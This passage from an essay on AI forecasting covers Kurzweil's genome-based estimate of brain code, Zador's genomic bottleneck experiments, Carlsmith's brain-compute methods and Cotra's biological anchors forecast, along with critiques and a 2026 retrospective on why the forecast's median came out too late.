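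Other parts of Hanson's view have held up better. Radiology closely fits it, since most of its models do one narrow job each, and Waymo's engineers have had to deal with unusual road situations one at a time. Hanson also told Open Philanthropy that competitors would usually be able to copy or complement one another's innovations. In July 2026 the BabyVision scores of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot were within five points of each other, as he would predict. Developers also still make many small improvements to their models, so a general method hasn't eliminated detailed work.

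The main problem with Hanson's argument is its assumption that artificial code would keep resembling the code that people write. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* mentions machine learning only briefly, as the source of "a few parts" of artificial code. Those parts have since become the most capable software. Like brain code as Hanson describes it, a trained network is a large, densely connected package, produced by a long search and hard to divide into units that work alone. He may well have been right that this kind of code is good at general tasks, and still have underestimated how soon engineers could produce it.

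Language models also make it possible to meet his challenge to describe the difference in economic terms. The main cost of ordinary software is programmers' time, and each new function needs more of it. A general model costs a great deal to train, but the same training produces abilities in many fields, and developers can make the model more capable by spending more on computing power and data. The number of programmers therefore limits progress in general models much less than in ordinary software.

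In September 2019, Hanson still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risks, partly because people would know more later, as he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Within a few years, language models could do a wide range of tasks well, and the sizes of Linux and Google's repository would not have helped anyone predict them.

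## Kurzweil's estimate from the genome

Hanson expected general AI to need a great deal of code because the brain has so many different parts. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who also forecast when hardware would match the brain, thought much less code would be enough, and he estimated the amount from the genome, the DNA that a person inherits. Every brain grows from a genome, so the genome's length limits how much design evolution can pass on. His estimate therefore covers the length of the program but not learned content.

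### The calculation

In August 2010, Kurzweil presented the estimate at the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology. The journalist Ganapati reports the steps in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*.

1. The human genome has three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA.
2. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
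3. Much of the genome is repetitive, and compressing it without losing anything leaves about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that is for the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. This is equivalent to about a million lines of code.

Six billion bits is 750 million bytes, but the rounding hardly matters. The last step, converting bytes to lines of code, is looser. It allows 25 bytes per line and compares a compressed genome with uncompressed code. Source code often compresses to about a quarter of its size, so a typical 40-character line would take about 10 bytes, and 25 million bytes would be 2.5 million lines instead of one million.

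Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* raises other choices, such as whether to count both copies of the genome, one inherited from each parent. Counting both doubles the raw total but adds little after compression, because the copies are nearly identical. The half in step 4 seems to be a guess, though correcting it could at most double the answer. Even without the compression or the halving, the estimate would be 30 million lines (750 million bytes at 25 bytes a line), slightly fewer than in the Linux kernel.

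Kurzweil wanted to rebut the idea that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He did not propose to build a brain by reading the genome, and he told the conference that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Terry Sejnowski, who runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

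The first news report said that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that he meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. A corrected version of the story, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives 2030. Kurzweil based this date on his expectation that the tools for studying the brain would improve exponentially. The genome calculation includes no date, although a later forecast, biological anchors, used the genome's size as one of its inputs.

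### Myers, Kurzweil and Novella

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the calculation within days. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the brain's design is not in the genome at all, calling the genome the data and development the program. The genome contains molecular tools and the switches that turn them on and off. The brain takes shape as hundreds of billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings, so deriving the brain from the genome would require simulating all of development.

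One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists had to discover its role by experiment, since they couldn't tell from its sequence which other proteins it works with. Myers mocked Kurzweil for supposedly reducing RHEB to 12 bytes. This is unfair because it applies the average compression of the whole genome to a single gene, while most of that compression comes from repeated stretches of DNA. With three DNA letters for each amino acid, the gene needs 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes, and would compress much less than the genome as a whole. But Myers is right that biologists can't work out what the protein does from those 138 bytes alone.

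He also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right. By the end of that year DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins, but knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to describe its functions completely.

Kurzweil replied that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that the brain's design is repetitive, with the cerebellum repeating a module of four neuron types about ten billion times and the cortex repeating a more complicated module about a billion times.

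In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers compared the genome to an Intel processor. He argued that counting the chip's transistors would not show that Microsoft Word is simple, and that a perfect copy of the chip would not include the game *Halo*. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a million lines of code could describe an adult's mind, but a poor one to Kurzweil, who had excluded experience from his estimate. Programmers wrote Word and *Halo* separately and added them to the chip, much as experience adds knowledge to a brain.

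The neurologist Steven Novella gave both men partial credit but sided more with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). His main objection to Kurzweil was that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, binocular vision needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also denied that the modules are simply repeated, since each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body. Repetition describes the primary visual cortex fairly well, because its neurons form a grid that matches the visual field, but Novella saw no reason to expect the same of the areas involved in abstract thought.

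Novella is right about development, but it adds less to the program than he suggests. Babies in Lagos and Oslo see different things, yet nearly all of them learn to see in depth. They need ordinary visual experience, which a machine can get from a camera without more code. The differences between modules could also be learned from experience, in which case programmers don't have to write them. Otherwise, the genome has to contain rules that produce them, and Kurzweil's figure already includes those rules.

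The date is the weakest part of Kurzweil's case. Myers objected that he never measured how much scientists already knew about the brain, how much they still had to learn, or how fast they were learning it. Without those figures, "exponential" progress could lead to any date.

### A short program can be hard to find

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi, so those digits have low Kolmogorov complexity even though they look random and take time to compute. Similarly, the interactions between proteins in a growing embryo may be extremely hard to simulate and still add nothing to the length of the design. Myers's point about interacting proteins is therefore mostly about how much computation the program needs to run.

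A program can be short and still be hard to find. An encryption key of 128 bits is only 16 bytes long, but someone trying a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to guess it. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, and the number of possible programs of that length has about 60 million digits. Researchers don't search blindly, and many different programs might work, but we can't tell from the length alone whether finding one will take ten years or a thousand.

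Short programs can be harder to write than long ones. The shooting game *.kkrieger* has detailed textures, several weapons and a full soundtrack, yet takes up less than 100 kilobytes. Its programmers saved space by having the computer generate the scenery from compact rules. A version made with ordinary modern tools might be ten thousand times as large and much easier to make.

### Is a person simpler than Microsoft Word?

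The example of *.kkrieger* comes from a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong that followed Malmesbury's post *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*. Malmesbury argued that people can't build a working butterfly because butterflies are too simple, and that a human being is simpler than Microsoft Word. The second claim rests on a comparison like Kurzweil's, between the size of a genome and the size of a program.

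Several commenters objected that the comparison leaves out the machinery that reads the code. DNA does nothing without a cell, and one commenter guessed that lizard DNA in a human egg would not produce a lizard. A program's length also depends on its language. Solving a system of linear equations takes a small project in plain Basic but one line in Octave, a language designed for mathematics. A full comparison would have to express the person and Word in the same language.

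This objection is correct in principle, but it applies to software too. Microsoft Word's size doesn't include the operating system and processor it needs to run. The genome, by contrast, contains instructions for making most of the machinery that reads it, although it needs a working cell to start the process. One participant guessed that describing the missing machinery would add no more than 1 to 10 megabytes of C code. Adding 10 million bytes to Kurzweil's 25 million would raise his estimate by 40%.

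Another commenter defended the basic argument with an example about a spy. If the police intercept a note containing only "85", they can't tell what it means, but they know it contains little that the recipient didn't already know. In the same way, a genome with about 25,000 genes can specify only a limited number of particular connections, such as the one that makes a malnourished body burn less energy to keep warm.

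The comparison with Word is also flawed, because Word's file size mostly reflects how little its programmers needed to save space. Word once fit on about ten floppy disks, and its developers had less reason to keep it small once disks held more. The shortest program that behaves exactly like Word would probably be far smaller than the one Microsoft sells. The size of a genome and the size of a program are both only upper limits on complexity, so we can't compare them to tell which of two things is simpler.

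Genome length also varies for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours. Without compression, Kurzweil's method would allow many times as many lines of code for its brain as for a human brain.

### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador later used the size of the genome to infer how brains must be built. In a small enough animal, the genome could list every connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so marking every possible connection as present or absent takes 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, roughly 2,000 times as many.

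The human genome is far too small for such a list. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37, bits. The whole list would take

10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits,

which is about 600,000 times the six billion bits in the genome. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, an implausibly low figure, and the list is still about 17,000 times too long.

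Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He concludes that the genome must encode rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. More useful rules depend on cell-surface molecules that let a growing axon recognise the right kind of partner.

Even so, Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, because an animal that has to learn how to feed and flee may die before it learns. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts can walk within hours. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse fostered by the other species still digs the kind its own species digs. The wiring rules must therefore be compact but still produce quite specific behaviour.

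### An experiment with artificial genomes

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether such a small description can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they used a small neural network to represent the genome and a larger one to represent the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the whole large network one connection at a time.

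They trained the two networks together.

1. They trained the large network briefly on a task, such as reading handwritten digits.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths as closely as it could.
3. They used the small network to generate a new large network, which replaced the old one.
4. They repeated these steps 500 times.

Finally, they generated the large network again and tested it before any further training. Guessing would score 10% on either task in the table.

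| Task | Parameters in large network | Parameters in small network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digit task, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The ability therefore depended on which neurons were connected and how strongly, not just on the overall mix of strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network played very well from the start even after 3,500-fold compression.

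The head start did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, the generated network began with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as an ordinary one. The benefit for new tasks was mixed. A network generated for handwritten digits learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random values. A network generated for the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that inherited every connection from a trained network, although the small network that generated it had only 1/92 as many parameters.

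These ratios are far below the 600,000-fold compression that Zador's figures imply for a human brain. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could allow much greater compression. But the experiment doesn't show that a genome of human size could produce a network as capable as a human brain.

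The experiment also gave the genome much better information than evolution provides. In step 2, the small network learns directly from the large network's trained connections. Animals can't pass what they learn to their offspring in this way, and natural selection depends only on which animals survive and reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that compact descriptions of working networks exist, but not how long a search like evolution would take to find them.

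Later work suggests that the result applies to more than one type of network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used networks whose connections form loops and found that the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones and were much easier to compress. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value, which is closer to how real brains vary.

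### How much of recognition can be innate

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes amount to one bit for every 820,000 synapses in the neocortex, so nearly all the detail in the visual system must come from repeated rules, chance or experience. Simple innate preferences would still fit easily. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists a preference for face-like patterns before birth among the abilities that seem to be built into development. A crude picture of a face, with two dark blobs above a third on a grid of 20 by 20 black and white squares, takes 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

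The genome may also have room for rough innate categories. The small network for photographs has 14,958 parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 30,000 bytes, roughly a thousandth of Kurzweil's total for the brain. So lack of space in the genome doesn't rule out an inherited snake detector, though people must still learn recent categories such as buses. Zador thinks the circuits for processing faces may also be innate, while each person learns particular faces.

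In their transfer experiments, Shuvaev and colleagues first generated only the large network's first layer from the small network. The large network then reached 50% accuracy on house numbers after 3.2 passes through the training pictures, compared with 4.8 when its first layer was copied directly from a trained network. Inheriting the last two layers, which are more specific to the original categories, made learning slower than starting from random values. This suggests that, if brains are similar, evolution would do best to supply general features, such as edges, and leave most categories to experience.

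The genome's limited capacity weakens the argument from evolved skills. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, but all of it had to pass through a genome that can hold no more than 750 million bytes. Zador quotes this passage with approval and thinks machines will need brain-like wiring to do what people do. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since disproved this, with wiring quite unlike the brain's. His examples of animal skills, such as building a nest or stalking prey, have held up better.

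### The code behind a language model

Language models make it possible to compare Kurzweil's million lines with the code for a real system that learns many tasks. The shortest example is *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which contains the full algorithm for training and running a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python, without outside libraries. Everything else, he writes, "is just efficiency". *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) concedes that fitting the core technology of modern AI into 200 lines may be an oversimplification, and nobody could train a useful model with a program this slow.

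Karpathy's *nanochat* is more practical. It covers the whole process, from preparing text to chatting with the finished model, in 8,304 lines of code. Willison (2025) reports that running it for four hours on rented chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can just about hold a conversation.

Developers of larger models use longer programs to divide the work among many chips. *TorchTitan* (2024) compares the lengths of three such programs, including supporting tools.

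| Code | Lines |
|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 |
| nanochat | 8,304 |
| TorchTitan | 9,000 |
| DeepSpeed | 194,000 |
| Megatron-LM | 269,000 |
| Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | 1,000,000 |

TorchTitan's developers made this comparison to show how compact their system is. It is compact partly because they moved some of their work into PyTorch, a large library that TorchTitan and nanochat both use and that the table doesn't count. Like a genome, these programs depend on machinery that isn't counted in their length. The extra lines in the longer programs mainly make them faster and more flexible. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) describes how OpenGPT-X, a project that trains open language models, switched to Megatron-LM and cut the time for each training step by 75%.

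The trained parameters take up far more space than the code. TorchTitan's developers tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model whose eight billion parameters take up 16 billion bytes at two bytes each. At 40 characters a line, TorchTitan's own code takes up about 360,000 bytes, so the parameters are about 44,000 times as large. A program of well under a million lines can therefore produce a system with a great deal of learned content, as Kurzweil thought the genome does.

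This shows that Kurzweil was right to reject trillions of lines as a requirement for a capable general system. It doesn't confirm his figure for the brain, since a language model has no body to run and learns from text that people have already written. The length of these programs also could not have predicted when they would be written. A competent programmer could type Karpathy's 200 lines in an afternoon, but researchers took about 60 years to work out the design, from Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958 to the 2017 publication of the transformer, which modern language models are based on.

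Once researchers have the code, they also can't tell much from its length about how capable the model will be. According to Willison, training nanochat for 12 hours instead of four produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

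## Synapses, parameters and the biological anchors forecast

Code length is a poor guide to what a trained model can do, so forecasters usually compare models with the brain by parameter count and training computation. Parameters correspond roughly to synapses, and training computation is the total number of operations used to set the parameters.

Training computation is useful to forecasters because it has a price that follows a trend. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes training as an expensive, brute-force alternative to programming, because developers have to pay for a huge number of attempts at each task. Hanson's argument gave no date, but a forecaster can at least try to estimate how much computation it would take to train general AI and when someone could afford it.

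For a language model the sum is simple. When the model reads one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training computation is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Its parameter count is less than 0.2% of a hundred trillion synapses.

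Moravec's forecasts, including the one based on the retina, were about when a computer could run a program like the brain. Carlsmith points out that developers also have to train the program, which means running it a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go in training. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train a model comparable to the brain, so she needed a figure for the brain's computing power.

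### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith supplied one in 2020, after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

1. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model what the brain's cells do, in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
2. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scales up, as Moravec did.
3. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to find a ceiling.
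4. The communication method uses the rate at which parts of the brain exchange information.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which he describes in his summary for Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach synapses every second. The simplest model of a spike's effect on the next neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

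Modelling the brain also requires computing whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons again comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thinks the computation needed to model the synaptic changes that produce learning probably falls within the same range, though he is less sure of that. Neurons also communicate through slower chemical signals and local electric fields. He expects these to add little to the total, because they are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes.

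For the functional method, Carlsmith considered the visual cortex as well as the retina. A network called EfficientNet-B2 labels a photograph with about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP, so ten photographs a second take 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. If the visual cortex has 3% of the brain's neurons and uses 1% of its capacity for this kind of labelling, and fully matching people would take 100 times as much computation, the whole brain would need about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his guesses for the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up", so this estimate only weakly supports the mechanistic range.

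The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, and he hadn't checked the estimates from the communication method.

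Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He compares his task to planning a bridge when you have seen only one other. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the minimum computing power that general AI needs, and a forecast of when general AI will arrive depends on that minimum.

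### Cotra's forecast

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released her forecast as a draft in 2020 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were still "very much in flux". She estimated when a project could afford to train a single model capable of being transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her method, which is known as biological anchors because each estimate of the computation needed starts from something in biology.

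The anchors with the most weight are the three neural network anchors. A rounded version of the calculation goes as follows.

1. **Brain computing power.** Cotra took 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s from Carlsmith's work.
2. **Model size.** She assumed that a model would need ten times as much, because engineers might use computation less efficiently than the brain. This gives 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For text, that is three or four words. At the ratio found in existing networks, such a model has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
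3. **Training data.** Bigger models need more examples. One example per parameter is close to what her figures imply, so the model needs 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples.
4. **Length of each example.** This is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra used a range of one to 1,000 subjective seconds for the short-horizon anchor, with a midpoint of about 30.
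5. **Training computation.** Multiplying these together gives 10<sup>16</sup> × 30 × 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or about 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP.

The medium-horizon anchor uses examples lasting 1,000 to a million subjective seconds (17 minutes to 12 days), and the long-horizon anchor uses examples lasting a million to a billion (12 days to 32 years). The same multiplication gives 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP for the medium horizon and 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP for the long horizon, three to ten times more than Cotra's figures.

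Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast, and Karnofsky explains why it is hard to judge. Writing an essay may take a day, which suggests that a model needs a million day-long attempts to learn to write one. But a model that has practiced writing a good next sentence a million times might produce the whole essay one sentence at a time. If the most valuable work can be split up this way, short horizons are enough.

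The other anchors use different biological quantities. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up, which Cotra took to be the first 32 years. That is about a billion seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s the total is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. She set her median ten thousand times higher because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because DeepMind had already used a large amount of computation to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and the result was not transformative.

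The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It corresponds to a search for a good learning system in which each example is a period of learning that lasts years. With 750 million parameters, one example per parameter, about three years (10<sup>8</sup> seconds) per example and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, the total is 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup>, or close to 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.

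The evolution anchor counts all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Her median of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, spread over 600 million years, works out to about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
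|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The weights are Epoch AI's. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) lists 20% for the short horizon instead of 15%. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

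These are the amounts of computation needed with 2020 methods. To get a date, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed roughly every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. In Karnofsky's summary, training a model of the required size on tasks lasting days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, so the forecast depended heavily on these trends.

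The result was a 10% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the method would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers might lack the data or face regulation. She also thought it would underestimate the chance in the distant future, when developers would probably have found an easier way to build it.

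### What a tenfold error does to the date

The brain's computing power is the most uncertain biological measurement in the forecast, so it is worth working out how much it matters. After 2025, falling prices contribute 1/2.5 = 0.4 doublings a year to the computation a project can afford, rising spending contributes 1/2 = 0.5, and better algorithms contribute about 1/3 = 0.33. Together that is 1.23 doublings a year. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it takes

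3.3 / 1.23 = 2.7 years.

If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the lifetime anchor's forecast moves 2.7 years later. The neural network anchors' forecasts move about 5.4 years later. A model ten times as large also needs about ten times as many examples, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation. After spending reaches its ceiling, progress slows to 0.73 doublings a year, and the delays grow to 4.5 and 9 years.

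Moving from the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, to the high end, 10<sup>17</sup>, shifts the neural network anchors by about 22 years, even while spending is still rising. That is a large part of the gap between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2060. But faster progress shrinks the effect of any error in the brain estimate, and progress turned out to be much faster than Cotra assumed.

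### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Kurzweil, Open Philanthropy and others, in which each speaker corrects the previous speaker's mistake and makes a similar one.

Yudkowsky's central example is energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, so the comparison is obviously useless. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details of either.

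He pointed out that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion sequential steps a second. A fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse isn't true, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. He was confident that someone who understood intelligence well could build a mind as capable as ours with less computing power than the brain uses.

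In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power general AI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec and Cotra could graph the first, but nobody can graph the other two. He also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put AI 30 years away.

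### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky responded to the comparison with energy by saying he would take power consumption seriously as a measure if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if machines had reached insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation met the first two conditions fairly well and was the better measure.

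This is a good answer to the charge that computation is irrelevant, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about the brain. A steady relationship between computation and ability shows that more computation will help, but not how much is enough. Cotra estimated that amount from biology, and Yudkowsky argues that it can't be estimated that way.

Karnofsky's other reply was that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the forecast. Cotra argued that once a brute-force method is affordable, someone will use it or a cheaper one, so her date is roughly the latest we should expect. She did not assume that developers would use the methods of 2020. Karnofsky made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he defended the method while conceding most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him. He also noted that the method doesn't commit anyone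 to a date 30 years away. His own median was about 2060, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis and expected transformative AI within 15 years.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about an upper limit. It works only if the brute-force method would succeed at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He expected GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4. Later progress counts against that prediction. The best models are still large neural networks and are far more capable than GPT-3, although developers have also added new kinds of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

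He was right that developers would find methods that needed less compute than the one Cotra had described. His example was the mixture-of-experts design, in which a network uses only some of its parameters on each token. He didn't expect that design to prove useful, but developers now use it widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token.

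### Why the median was too late

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most research on AI, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. A model for this narrower job could be smaller, and developers could train it on shorter examples.

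Most of the error came from a different part of the calculation, the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. A developer with twice as many chips and algorithms that need half as many operations has four times as much effective computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published in February 2026 on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to her model in 2023, had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms.

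Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected gains of about 30% a year, while the actual rate was 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody can directly measure progress towards a model that doesn't exist. But AlexNet's accuracy had become easy to match, and algorithms improve faster on difficult tasks, where researchers still have obvious improvements to make.

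Some critics had noticed this weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist observed that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and based her estimate of it mostly on one paper. Hobbhahn proposed that better algorithms halve the compute required every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and assumed a model about a third as large as the brain instead of ten times as large. Yudkowsky had joked that Cotra could adjust the rate of algorithmic progress to arrive at 30 years.

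Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into it in 2025 and got about 2030. Alexander counts this in the approach's favour, because correcting one or two numbers would have given a forecast far ahead of its time. That gives the approach too much credit, because the 2030 date matches what many forecasters already believed in 2025, and transformative AI hasn't arrived to confirm that they were right.

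The retrospective also shows that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median, because the anchors that are too high and those that are too low roughly cancel out. The extreme anchors widened the range of dates, but the growth rates did more to determine the median.

### The anchors and the models of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts or training computation of their best models, so a comparison has to use outside estimates and published figures for other models.

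| Model | Year | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Google's PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion in use at a time) | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 2025 | Not published | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Epoch AI's estimate) |

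All of these models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. If the brain has a hundred trillion synapses, Kimi K2 has about 1% as many parameters, and a three-hundredth of the 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> that Cotra's calculation requires.

These models also use little computation per subjective second. Llama 3.1 405B does about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A person reads three or four words a second, which is about five tokens, so the model needs 2 × 405 billion × 5, or 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, FLOP to process the same amount of text. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 250 times higher, and Cotra's estimate for a transformative model is 2,500 times higher. Carlsmith's estimate is about 3,000 times the figure for Kimi K2.

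This comparison is somewhat too favorable to the models, because a brain also sees, hears and controls a body while it reads, and recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a question. Still, by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research. If they are anywhere near the size of the published models, a lot of skilled work needs much less computing power than the brain has, as Yudkowsky expected.

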